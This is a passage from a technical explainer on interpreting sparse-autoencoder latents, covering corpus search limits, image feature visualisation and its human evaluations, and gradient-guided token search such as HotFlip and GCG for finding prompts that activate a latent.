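The scores of individual latents were much less stable. Van der Ben and colleagues listed the ten most interpretable of 250 latents using examples from the Pile, then did the same with C4. On one of their four scores, the two lists overlapped less than chance would predict, and chance predicts an average of only 0.4 shared latents. The Pile and C4 are both general collections, so latents specific to one kind of text seem unlikely to explain this. Even two random draws from the same corpus produced near-chance overlap on three of the four scores.

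Although the scores varied, the explanations stayed similar by automatic measures, so this doesn't show that latents change their apparent meaning as neuron 221 did. However, those measures might rate "Dream" and "DreamWorks" as nearly the same. Each corpus also supplied only 320,000 tokens, about a tenth of what Neuronpedia used for GPT-2, so a latent that activates on 0.01% of tokens would activate about 32 times. A latent's interpretability score can therefore depend heavily on which few examples the search finds.

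### Patterns that the corpus lacks

A corpus of 3.1 million tokens is small compared with what a language model reads in training, so many of the patterns that the model has learned will be missing from it. Suppose a pattern occurs on average once in 10 million tokens. The expected number of occurrences in Neuronpedia's GPT-2 corpus is

24,576 × 128 / 10,000,000 ≈ 0.31.

If occurrences are independent, the probability of finding none is e^(−0.31), or about 73%. The probability of finding three or more is only 0.4%, and a reader would need at least about three to notice what they have in common. The search would need to cover 30 million tokens to have a 95% chance of finding even one.

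Occurrences often cluster in real text, which makes the problem worse. A rare name, for example, is likely to appear several times in the same article. If the pattern always appears in groups of three, the expected number of groups is about 0.10, and the probability that the corpus contains none rises to 0.90.

When Paulo and colleagues searched 10 million tokens of web text in 256-token passages, 15% of the latents in a large Gemma 2 9B SAE never activated. The figure fell to 5% with 1,024-token passages, the length used to train the SAE, presumably because some latents need more context than a short passage provides. On the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never activated, even with 256-token passages. Most of the latents that never activated in the first search therefore respond to inputs it didn't include.

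When no example in the dataset activates a latent, the search has obviously found no trigger. A missed trigger is harder to notice when a latent has a common trigger that activates it moderately and a rare one that activates it strongly, because the search still returns a full list of examples, all of the common trigger. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), generated inputs activated 31% of 512 latents more strongly than the top example from a 10-million-token corpus did.

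### Features that always occur together

Even a very large corpus can't show which of two features a latent responds to if they always occur together in it. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent labelled "mentions of living rooms". It distinguished English sentences containing the phrase "living room" from others with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) When the researchers translated the test into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all. None of 15 translations activated it as much as the English. In an English corpus, nearly every mention of a living room uses those two words, so the top examples cannot show whether the latent responds to the idea of a living room or to the phrase.

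The same problem arises with labels for more abstract concepts, such as reasoning. To find reasoning latents, researchers often compare activations on step-by-step solutions with activations on ordinary text, and keep the latents whose activations differ most. But the solutions also contain many words such as "wait" and "let", so some of these latents may be responding to the words alone. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, took the top 100 latents from each comparison, found the words that activated each one most, and inserted a few of those words into text that involved no reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the latents.

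Ma and colleagues argue that sparsity makes this outcome likely, because representing a single recurring word incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than representing a varied activity. Suppose the model's activation on a reasoning passage has a component of 1 along a direction for "wait". The rest of the reasoning is spread over 100 perpendicular directions, with a typical size of 0.1 in each, and differs from passage to passage. If the SAE's decoder has a latent for each of these directions, the best reconstruction under an L1 penalty shrinks every component by a fixed amount and sets components smaller than that amount to zero. If the amount is 0.2, the "wait" component shrinks to 0.8 and about 95% of the others become zero. The combined squared size of the others equalled that of "wait" before the penalty, but only about 1% of it remains afterwards.

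This is a simplified model of reconstruction with fixed directions, and it doesn't describe how an SAE learns those directions. Ma and colleagues also use a strict definition, under which a reasoning latent must ignore wording. A latent for "wait" could still matter to reasoning if the model tends to write "wait" before it reconsiders an answer. But its top examples would all be passages of reasoning, and someone who read only those would label it a latent for reasoning in general instead of for the word "wait".

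### Labels that go beyond the examples

Most people who use Neuronpedia read a latent's label before its examples, and the label can introduce further errors. The examples for the "Dream" latent may not show which label is right, because both labels fit any passage about DreamWorks. Only passages with other uses of "Dream" can distinguish them. The page's list of words that the latent makes more likely includes "Chaser" and "scape" but not "Works", which is slight evidence for the broader label. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a clearer mistake, in which a latent that picked out text about Italy with an AUC of 0.989 had the label "names of researchers and scientific authors". A handful of top examples with Italian researchers' names could produce that label, though the cause of this error is unknown.

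Graham and colleagues found two misleading cases when they compared constructed prompts with Neuronpedia's data. In one, the top dataset examples suggested that a latent responds mainly to recent celebrities, but prompts built with EPO and its variants activated it more strongly by naming famous people from the past. The apparent preference for recent celebrities may therefore reflect the corpus more than the latent.

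For the other latent, which fires mostly on the number "1", the misleading part was Neuronpedia's description. Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4o the description and the top examples and asked it to write text that would activate the latent, but the description misled it. The EPO-based methods, which used neither the description nor the examples, found inputs that activated the latent strongly. A larger corpus would probably not have prevented this error, because "1" is one of the most common tokens. Whoever writes the label has to notice that the examples share this one digit, not just numbers or lists in general.

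Graham and colleagues chose these two cases as illustrations, so we can't use them to estimate how often labels are wrong. A broader comparison suggests that labels and examples often leave something out. For 81% of the Gemma latents they could compare, the top dataset examples activated the latent more strongly than the text GPT-4o wrote after seeing those examples. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a newer model might infer more from the same material.

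### Checking an interpretation

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend searching several corpora. This would have exposed the problem with neuron 221, and it makes rare patterns less likely to be missing. It doesn't help when all the corpora share a gap, as several English corpora would for the "living room" latent. Disagreement between corpora can also be hard to interpret. If a latent looks clear on Wikipedia and confusing on GitHub, it may be specific to encyclopaedic text, or the GitHub sample may be unrepresentative by chance. Repeating the search with a fresh sample from each corpus helps distinguish these explanations.

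Sampling from every activation range guards against being misled by top examples that are unlike the rest. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes a version that needs no labels. The test takes four passages from one tenth of a latent's activation range and adds an intruder that doesn't activate the latent. A language model then has to find the intruder, which it would do 20% of the time by guessing. The results show at which strengths the latent's examples have something in common. Because the four passages always come from the same tenth, a latent that responds strongly to one pattern and weakly to another could pass at every level, so someone still has to compare the levels. The samples also come only from the corpus and cannot reveal the gaps that absorption leaves.

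Counterexamples can reveal such gaps if they are close to the proposed pattern. Random passages are too easy a test. Most latents activate on less than 0.1% of the data, as Paulo and colleagues point out, so a random passage is unlikely even to contain the relevant word. Passages with a 2 or a 7 in the same position would test whether a latent responds only to "1" or to all numbers. Paulo and colleagues suggest taking counterexamples from passages that activate similar latents, meaning those with nearby decoder directions.

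A language model can also write inputs to test what a latent detects. For the candidate reasoning latents that did not respond to inserted words, Ma and colleagues had a model propose what each one detects and then try to prove the proposal wrong. The model wrote passages that contained no reasoning but still activated the latents. It also paraphrased the top reasoning passages, keeping their meaning but lowering the activation. None of the candidates met their definition of a reasoning latent after these tests. *SAGE* (2025) describes an AI agent that automates a similar cycle of hypotheses and tests for latents in general.

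These tests depend on a person or model thinking of the right alternative. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search for latents matching a given concept, reports that latents which looked right on an agent's own test sentences often did worse on texts the agent had not seen. Success depended less on how many latents an agent searched than on how informative its counterexamples were. For example, an agent that tests a "living room" latent only on English sentences about kitchens and bedrooms will not discover that the latent fails to activate on French text about living rooms.

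## How are images optimised to activate a latent, and can the results be trusted?

Optimisation can construct inputs that no dataset contains. This is easiest with images, and several careful tests of whether constructed inputs are informative also used images.

### Gradient ascent on pixels

The procedure starts with an image of random noise. A program runs the image through the network, reads off the activation of the chosen unit, and works backwards through the network's calculations to find the gradient. The gradient has one entry for each colour value of each pixel, which gives the rate at which the activation would rise if that value increased. The program then moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. If t is the image, x(t) the network's activation vector, f_i(x(t)) the latent's activation and η the step size, each step is:

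t ← t + η ∇ₜ f_i(x(t))

For a neuron, the neuron's activation replaces f_i. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) used 2,560 such steps per image on InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, meaning that it applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Each filter produces a grid of activations, called a channel, and one can maximise either the activation at one position or the average over the grid. Olah and colleagues mostly used whole channels. Maximising the average favours images filled with copies of a pattern, much as maximising the mean over tokens favours prompts that keep a latent active throughout.

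### Why the first result is noise

With no further constraints, this procedure produces images that activate the unit strongly but look like static. The noise is high-frequency, meaning that brightness and colour change sharply from one pixel to the next. Olah and colleagues found that some of what the neuron detects appears after enough steps, but the noise dominates it. They relate the noise to adversarial examples, inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to change a network's output.

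The source of the noise is not fully understood, but part of the explanation is that many layers move their filters across the image more than one pixel at a time. A filter that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time covers pixels 1–3, then 3–5, then 5–7. Pixels 3 and 5 each fall in two of these windows, and pixels 4 and 6 in only one. If every filter weight is 1 and all windows count equally, the gradient at pixels 3 to 6 is 2, 1, 2, 1. Each optimisation step therefore brightens every second pixel twice as much as its neighbours, even though the filter weights are equal. In two dimensions, the result is a checkerboard.

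### Keeping the image natural

A regulariser lowers the score of such patterns or makes them harder to reach. The simplest kind subtracts a penalty from the activation. An L2 penalty is based on the sum of the squared pixel values, so it discourages extreme values. Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with brightness values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has a total variation of 4, while the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The penalty also discourages genuine edges, such as the one in the second row. Blurring the image at every step has the same drawback. A filter that blurs everything except edges helps slightly.

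Another approach is to transform the image at random before each optimisation step. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, enlarged or shrank it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again. Optimisation then builds up only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes. A fine checkerboard often stops activating the unit because shifting it by one pixel turns it into its own negative, while a dog's ear remains recognisable after the same shift.

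The program can also adjust waves instead of pixels. Any image is a sum of waves, from coarse ones that span the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel, and in photographs the coarse waves are much stronger. Olah and colleagues adjust the strength of each wave, scaled by how strong it usually is. Let c be a wave's strength and s its usual strength, and let the program adjust u, where c = su. The gradient for u is s times the gradient for c, and each change in u changes c by s times as much, so a step of plain gradient ascent changes the wave's strength s² times as much as it would if the program adjusted c directly. If a coarse wave is usually ten times as strong as a fine one, its strength changes 100 times as fast for the same gradient in c.

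This scaling changes the route the search takes but does not move the peaks, so the fine patterns could in principle still appear after enough steps. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether the technique only speeds up the search or also leads it to different peaks, but it reduced the noise when they used no other regulariser. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) describes a stricter 2023 method called MACO, which fixes the strength of every wave at its value in a typical image. The program can then adjust only the phases, which determine where each wave's crests fall.

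The strongest regularisers are learned from real images. For example, one can train a second network to generate realistic pictures and then search only among the pictures it can produce. The results look the most like photographs, but it is unclear which parts reflect the network under study and which come from the generator. If the generator only produces dumbbells with an arm attached, an arm in the result is weak evidence that the unit responds to arms.

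Olah and colleagues place all these methods on a spectrum. Optimisation without a regulariser is at one end and leads to adversarial examples. Dataset search is at the other end and finds realistic inputs, but these carry all the accidental correlations of the dataset. For text, a reward for fluency acts as the regulariser.

### One optimum shows one facet

Even a clean image can mislead about what a unit detects, because each optimisation run finds only one local maximum of the unit's activation. Optimising an image for one InceptionV1 neuron produced eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested that the neuron detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once and rewarded them for being different. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had edges that curved upwards, so the neuron seemed to respond mainly to fur. Dataset examples broadly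 supported this, including a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

To measure how different the images are, the method describes each one by the channels that are active together. For image a, the entry for channels i and j is the product of their activations at each position, summed over all positions:

Gᵃᵢⱼ = Σ_positions (activation of channel i) × (activation of channel j)

This table, called a Gram matrix, reflects an image's textures but not where they are. The diversity term treats each table as one long vector and adds up the cosine similarities between them, with a minus sign:

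C = −Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gᵃ, Gᵇ)

The program maximises C together with the activations. If one image activates only the first channel and another activates only the second, their cosine similarity is 0, so C is 0. If both activate only the first channel, their similarity is 1 and C is −2, because the sum includes the pair in both orders.

Rewarding images for differing from each other can also create artefacts. Olah and colleagues saw unrelated details such as eyes appear, and the images for a ball neuron did not separate into different kinds of ball, such as a football and a golf ball. They also found a neuron whose diverse images showed cats, foxes and cars, and took such cases as a sign that neurons may be the wrong units to study. An SAE latent should respond to fewer unrelated things, but a latent for balls would still respond to several kinds that look different.

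### Curve detectors and golf balls

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) applied the same method to SAE latents in five early layers of InceptionV1. Earlier researchers had found neurons in this network that each respond to curves in a particular orientation, but some orientations had no neuron. Some of Gorton's SAE latents matched the known neurons, and others responded to curves in several of the missing orientations.

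In addition to using the optimised images as evidence for this, Gorton drew artificial curves with a range of orientations and radii and measured how strongly each latent responded. For latents in general, Gorton sampled photographs from ten equal intervals of activation. Gorton presents these results as examples and doesn't estimate how many latents are this clear.

An accurate image of what activates a latent doesn't show whether the latent is a good unit. In one case, a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations split mainly into three latents, one for each orientation and one for both. Gorton suspected that the double-curve latent was a failure of the SAE and trained two more SAEs with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve latent fell and those of the two single-curve latents rose. An optimised image could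 have accurately shown what activated the double-curve latent, even though that latent seems to depend heavily on the choice of penalty.

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used optimised images as one step in a method for editing image classifiers. The main experiments used ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, fine-tuned to recognise ten kinds of object. The SAE reads the 512 numbers that the network computes just before its final classification layer. In the notation used here, Flovik looks for the image t that maximises:

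f_i(x(t)) − λ₁‖t‖² − λ₂ TV(t)

TV(t) = Σ √[(t_{c,r+1,s} − t_{c,r,s})² + (t_{c,r,s+1} − t_{c,r,s})²]

The first term is the latent's activation, the second is the L2 penalty, and TV is the total variation. The value of colour c in row r and column s is t_{c,r,s}, and the sum covers all colours and positions. λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. At every step, the program also pads, shifts, scales and rotates the image at random. For one latent, the noise first developed circular shapes and then the texture of a golf ball.

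Flovik's encoder has no activation function, so latents can be negative as well as positive. This avoids zero gradients for inactive latents, but maximising a latent then shows only one end of its range. A strongly negative activation may be just as meaningful, and finding the pattern that produces it would require minimising the latent too.

The golf ball latent was an easy case. In this small classifier, most classes had one dominant latent, and its image mostly confirmed the class label. Flovik also edited the model, which showed something the images could not: how much the model relied on a latent to recognise each class. Suppressing the dominant latent for churches reduced the model's accuracy on churches to almost zero and had little effect on other classes. Another latent responded to towers, both on churches and on old column-shaped petrol pumps. Suppressing it made the model worse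 at recognising petrol pumps but hardly affected churches, probably because the model can also recognise churches by features such as stained glass.

### Vision transformers

Flovik also trained an SAE on a vision transformer, but showed where in photographs its latents were active instead of optimising images to activate them. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens, so each patch has its own activation vector.

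Even dataset examples can be hard to interpret. According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), latents in early layers often activate on only a few patches of an image, sometimes just one, so the paper displays the most activating patches instead of whole images. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports that some latents instead respond to properties spread over the image, and that highlighting the patches where they activate may not reveal those properties.

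Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, optimised images for latents in vision transformers. They trained one SAE with 6,144 latents on three models at once (DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard classifier). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but training requires the latents computed from one model to reconstruct the activations of all three, so a given latent should have a similar meaning in each. Thasarathan and colleagues then used MACO to maximise the same latent in each model, producing a separate image for each.

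Many of the images were recognisable, including curves, crosses, keypads and objects seen from above. The DINOv2 images showed simpler patterns at a much larger scale than the others did. One latent activated on brown grass in photographs, but its optimised images for some of the models also contained birds. Thasarathan and colleagues suggest that animals influence this latent too. This is a useful lead that the highlighted photographs did not provide, but the birds could also be a by-product of the optimisation. Comparing the latent's activation on the same patch of grass with and without a bird could test this.

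Caution is warranted because older methods work poorly on these networks. Görgün and colleagues constructed images for the classes of five networks and checked whether each network classified them as intended. One large vision transformer did so for 25% of images made with the wave-based method of Olah and colleagues and 44% of those made with MACO. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, chose the intended class for only 2% and 4% of the same images, respectively. Many of the images consisted of repeated fragments.

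Görgün and colleagues propose VITAL, which makes the network's internal activations on the constructed image resemble those on real images, instead of maximising the target activation. Suppose a channel has activations of 9, 7, 8 and 6 at four positions in the constructed image, and 0, 0, 1 and 5 in a real one. VITAL matches them by rank, so it pushes the 9 towards 5, the 8 towards 1, and the other two towards 0. This penalises images that repeat a pattern everywhere, because they produce too many high values. For inner neurons, VITAL also weights each activation by how much it contributes to the neuron, so that grass behind a bird doesn't appear in the image constructed for a beak detector.

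With VITAL, the same transformer classified 99.8% of the images as intended, and CLIP was right for 68%, similar to its 65% on real photographs. In a study with 58 participants, people described VITAL's images in words closer to the true class. But for inner neurons, VITAL is guided by the real image patches in a dataset that are most relevant to the neuron. If the dataset lacks a pattern, the constructed image will probably lack it too, yet finding such patterns is one of the main reasons for optimising. The tests covered classes, neurons and directions found by another technique, but not SAE latents.

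### Do optimised images help people predict activations?

If an image shows what a unit responds to, someone who studies the image should be able to predict which other images activate the unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on channels of InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The reference images were either optimised with the method of Olah and colleagues or taken from a dataset.

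Optimised images helped the ten participants in the first experiment, who were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With natural images they were right 92% of the time, felt more confident, and gave correct answers almost four seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people found a larger advantage for natural images, 91% against 72%. With a single reference image, the scores were 73% for natural images and about 65% for optimised ones. Experts did no better than laypeople, and participants did not do significantly better on channels chosen for their clear visualisations than on random ones.

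The comparison favours natural images in one respect, because the photographs participants judged were also natural. Borowski and colleagues answer that people mostly want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. The two photographs also came from opposite extremes of the channel's range, which made the task as easy as possible. It would be harder to choose between two photographs that activate the channel similarly.

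Advocates of optimisation could still argue that it separates causes from correlations, for example by showing whether a unit detects dogs' eyes or whole faces. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by checking whether people could predict the effect of an intervention. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, one with a square placed where it reduced the activation most and the other with a square where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

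| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Optimised | 67% |
| Natural, mixed or partly blurred | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

The study recruited 323 people online, and each saw only one kind of reference image. The partly blurred images were photographs with only the most important part left sharp. Even without references, people did better than chance, and choosing the copy where the main object remained visible would have been right 63% of the time. Optimised images helped a little, but no more than photographs did. The squares were all the same size, which limited how precisely they could cover the part that mattered. A test with finer interventions might have found a difference.

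Both studies used one visualisation method from 2017 on channels of one network, many of which were polysemantic. SAE latents may well score higher, because a less polysemantic unit should be easier to recognise from either kind of image. It is not known whether the gap between natural and optimised images would remain.

### Does the network process them like photographs?

An optimised image may activate a unit through a different path in the network than photographs do. To test this, *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) traced both kinds of image through InceptionV1 layer by layer. It used units in the last layer because each represents a known class, such as cats, so it is clear which photographs should activate it.

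At every layer, they compared the activations that two images produce, using a rank correlation. This is high if the units that are most active for one image are also the most active for the other. They calculated it for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a photograph and an optimised image of the same class. They then rescaled the results so that 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 means as similar as photographs of different classes:

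score = (s_optimised − s_different) / (s_same − s_different)

For example, if the similarity is 0.50 between two cat photographs, 0.30 between photographs of a cat and an aeroplane, and 0.32 between a cat photograph and an optimised image of a cat, the score is (0.32 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30), or 0.1.

The scores were roughly zero throughout the first two thirds of the network, meaning that an optimised image of a cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas were. The scores rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result. Some difference would be harmless in the earliest layers, which detect edges and colours, because a drawing of a cat can have different edges from a photograph. But the mismatch extended to layers that Olah and colleagues had described as detecting parts of objects. Geirhos and colleagues concluded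 that these images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the test supports. An image that isolated exactly what a unit responds to would leave out the sofas and lawns that cat photographs share, so even a perfect visualisation should score below 1. But scores near zero are hard to explain this way. The test is also not very informative about units in early layers, such as Gorton's curve detectors, because a signal that has passed through only a few layers has fewer routes to take. Geirhos and colleagues recommend the test as a check for new methods, but point out that passing it would not prove a method trustworthy. They also showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on natural images.

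### What a maximum can guarantee

A better optimiser might pass this check, but Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits that apply even to a perfect one. They treat a unit as a function f that assigns each image a value between 0 and 1. An ideal visualisation provides the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values. They then ask how well any rule could use this information to predict f on other images.

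One rule is to ignore the pictures and always guess the midpoint between the highest and lowest activations, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The first theorem is that no rule can guarantee a smaller error, even if we know that f is a neural network. Whatever rule we use, for any unit there is another with exactly the same visualisation for which the rule's error on some image is at least half the range.

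Two units can both reach 1 on image A and 0 on image B, yet the first is close to 0 on all images not very similar to A, while the second is close to 1 on all images not very similar to B. Their visualisations are identical, but on a third image C that resembles neither A nor B, the first unit is near 0 and the second near 1. The second theorem uses the same idea to show that the visualisation cannot guarantee a correct answer even to whether f(C), a unit's activation on C, is closer to its maximum or its minimum.

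Assuming that a unit is simple does little to help predict its activations on other images from the images that maximise and minimise it. Consider images with two pixels, p and q, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and the units 0.9p + 0.1q and 0.1p + 0.9q. Both units have their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, but when only p is white, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. If the images had only one pixel, the maximum and minimum would be enough to determine a linear unit's activation on every image. And if a unit's activation can change only slowly as the image changes, images similar to the one that maximises it must also have high activations.

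These worst-case results show that misleading units can exist, not that they are common in trained networks. They also cover every possible arrangement of pixels, most of which look like noise, and consider only the two extreme images. In practice, optimised images do carry information: participants in Borowski and colleagues' study used them to predict activations on photographs with 82% accuracy. But the theorems show that an image cannot prove how a unit behaves on other inputs, however good the optimiser.

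### Hypotheses to be tested

Olah and colleagues wrote that visualisation alone would not give a satisfactory understanding and described it as one building block among several. Its defenders can reply to these results that an optimised image is a source of hypotheses, which other methods then have to test. Olah and colleagues used the image of the dog's head in this way, and Gorton did the same with images of curves. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise treats SAE latents themselves as explanations to test by experiment. Geirhos and colleagues largely agree. They recommend visualisation for exploring a network but not for confirming what it does, and advise combining it with dataset examples.

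Researchers still disagree about whether optimised images suggest hypotheses that dataset examples would not. The human studies give no reason to prefer optimised images for predicting how a unit responds to ordinary photographs. But those studies did not test whether optimisation can reveal patterns missing from the dataset, or unexpected influences such as the birds in the grass. A few convincing discoveries of this kind would support the method better than high average scores would.

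The argument about maxima applies almost unchanged to text. Finding the prompt that activates a latent most doesn't show how strongly other prompts activate it, and a more powerful search cannot fix that. Text latents can also have several facets. A latent for greetings might have one peak at "Dear Sir" and another at "hey guys", and a single run will find at most one of them. Optimised prompts, like optimised images, should be compared with natural examples. This is easy because public tools already supply the examples, which is one reason Cardoso and colleagues give for testing their search method on SAE latents. People have now rated text prompts too, so conclusions about text need not rely on the results for images.

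The layer-by-layer results are less certain to carry over to language models. An optimised prompt is a strange combination of tokens that could each have appeared in the model's training data, whereas even the smallest patches of an optimised image can be unlike those in any photograph. One could run the same check on a language model by comparing its activations on optimised and natural prompts for a latent whose meaning is well established.

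Checkerboard gradients, total variation, small rotations and wave-based optimisation are specific to images. They all depend on pixels that vary smoothly and have neighbours of similar brightness, and tokens lack this structure.

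## How does gradient-guided token search work, and why does it get stuck?

Gradient ascent needs small steps, which a search over prompts cannot take because tokens are discrete. But a language model first converts each token to a vector, called its embedding, and all its later calculations are continuous. We can therefore compute how a latent's activation would change if an embedding moved slightly, even if no token matches the moved vector. Search methods for text differ in how they use this gradient to choose tokens.

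### Optimising vectors instead of tokens

The most direct method optimises embeddings by gradient ascent, as if they were pixels, then replaces each resulting vector with the nearest real embedding. Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, tried this on neurons in a small model trained on image captions. The optimised vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 with the nearest word embedding, and the words found this way activated the neurons less strongly than the best phrases from a corpus.

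The online essay *Language Model Features* objects that cosine similarities shrink as vectors get more entries, so a low value need not mean that the vector is far from every word. The objection has some merit, because the embeddings of Poerner and colleagues have 1,024 entries, and two random vectors of that size typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero. But even a vector that is close to a real word may be close to the wrong one. The same essay reports running GPT-2 on each of its 50,257 tokens to find the one that most activates each of four neurons. For the first neuron this was "Pwr", while gradient ascent on the embedding led to "for". The two methods also disagreed on the other three.

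In the essay's results for Llama, a larger model, gradient ascent on the first three neurons produced the first three entries of the vocabulary, in order. An untrained copy of the model gave the same results, so they probably come from the procedure and are weak evidence of what the neurons respond to.

Poerner and colleagues also tried optimising a mixture of tokens. A table X can represent the prompt, with a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is one-hot, meaning it has a 1 for the token at that position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying X by the embedding matrix M gives the same vectors as looking up the tokens' embeddings. If the entries of X may take any value, gradient ascent can change them gradually, but they can become very large or negative. Applying a softmax to each row prevents this by making its entries positive and sum to 1.

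The best mixture may still be far from any single token. Suppose two tokens have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the activation is the product of an embedding's two entries. Each token alone gives 0, while an equal mixture gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Gradient ascent will find the equal mixture, but a prompt can only contain whole tokens.

The Gumbel-Softmax method pushes the mixture towards a single token as the search proceeds. If q is the list of token weights at one position, the model receives a mixture with the weights

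p = softmax[(log q + g) / τ]

where g is random noise and τ is a temperature that the program gradually lowers. Leaving out the noise, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 stay the same at τ = 1 but become about 0.98 and 0.02 at τ = 0.1. The search can thus explore mixtures early on and has to settle on a token later.

On the caption model, this beat corpus search. One neuron helped to predict the word "race", and its best corpus phrase, about a horse race, activated it at 9.45. The optimised phrase reached 13.32 and contained words for both horse riding and motorcycles, so it also revealed a link to motorcycles that the corpus phrase had not.

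The method worked much less well on BERT. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that activated the neuron most, and the search often ended with a lower activation than it started with. To find out why, they let the search change only one word. In one sentence, the word that activated the neuron most was "hands", but it had a very low weight in the mixture. As the temperature fell, the mixture narrowed to three word fragments, none of which activated the neuron strongly. In another sentence the best word was "for", but the words with the most similar embeddings barely activated the neuron, so a search that follows the gradient may not move towards "for" even when it is nearby.

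Bäuerle and Wexler had more success reconstructing a sentence from the activations of a whole layer. Newer methods do this kind of task well. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025) describes an algorithm that optimises a relaxed one-hot table and exactly recovers 79.5% of random inputs of up to ten tokens from a model's outputs. The method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) works through the prompt one position at a time. It optimises a continuous vector, then runs the model on the nearest real tokens until one reproduces the known activations.

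These results show that continuous optimisation can work on language models, but reconstruction is an easier problem than visualisation. In reconstruction, the target is many numbers that together nearly determine the input, and the program can check whether it has found the answer. A latent gives only one number, which is usually zero, and nobody knows its maximum in advance. Thompson and colleagues considered optimisation in embedding space still too difficult for visualisation, so they searched over real tokens and used the gradient only to choose which ones to try.

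### One gradient for every swap

The way they use the gradient comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who looked for single-character changes that make a text classifier go wrong. Suppose position p holds token a, and let g be the gradient of the latent's activation with respect to the embedding at p. If the activation changed at a constant rate all the way from the embedding of a to that of another token b, the swap would change it by

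estimated gain = g · (e_b − e_a)

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings. The one-hot table gives this estimate for all tokens together. Because the embeddings are X times M, the gradient for the entry of X at position p and token b is g · e_b. Swapping a for b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated gain is the gradient for b minus the gradient for a. The second term is the same for every replacement at that position, so the highest gradients mark the replacements with the highest estimated gains. (Papers that minimise a loss, defined as the negative activation, look for the lowest gradients instead.)

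A ten-token GPT-2 prompt has 10 × 50,256 = 502,560 possible one-token swaps. Measuring the effect of every swap would require running the model on each resulting prompt, but one forward and one backward pass are enough to estimate them all.

### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

GCG uses the estimate to draw up a shortlist and then tests some of the shortlisted swaps by running the model. Cardoso and colleagues set it up for SAE latents as follows:

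1. Start with a prompt of ten tokens.
2. Run the model forwards and backwards to estimate the gain from every possible swap.
3. For each position, shortlist the 512 tokens with the highest estimates.
4. Make 32 candidate prompts by replacing the token at a random position with a random token from its shortlist.
5. Run the model on all the candidates and continue with the one that activates the latent most.
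6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until 50 rounds are complete.

The method is greedy because it always continues with the best candidate of the current round. Each coordinate is a position in the prompt. For each latent, Cardoso and colleagues ran the procedure on six prompts in parallel, with 1,600 candidates per prompt and 9,600 in total, and reported the best result.

The shortlists contain 10 × 512 = 5,120 swaps, of which GCG tests 32 per round. If exactly one of them would complete the pattern that the latent responds to, the chance of testing it in a given round is about 0.6%. Even if that swap stays on the shortlist for all 50 rounds, the search has about a one in four chance of trying it on that prompt. A shorter list would improve these odds, but the estimate would be more likely to exclude the right token. Thompson and colleagues report that shorter lists make the search converge faster.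 They suggest starting with a short list and lengthening it later, when the search needs more variety to keep improving.

### How the estimate can rank tokens wrongly

The gradient describes what happens when an embedding moves a very short distance, but swapping a token moves it all the way to another embedding. For example, suppose embeddings have two entries, u and v, and the latent's activation is

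f(u, v) = 0.5u + v − 1.5(u − 1)v

The current token's embedding is (1, 0), where the activation is 0.5 and the gradient is (0.5, 1). The two possible replacements are B, with embedding (0, 1), and C, with embedding (2, 1). Swapping in B changes the embedding by (−1, 1), so the estimated gain is −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. Swapping in C changes it by (1, 1), so the estimated gain is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.
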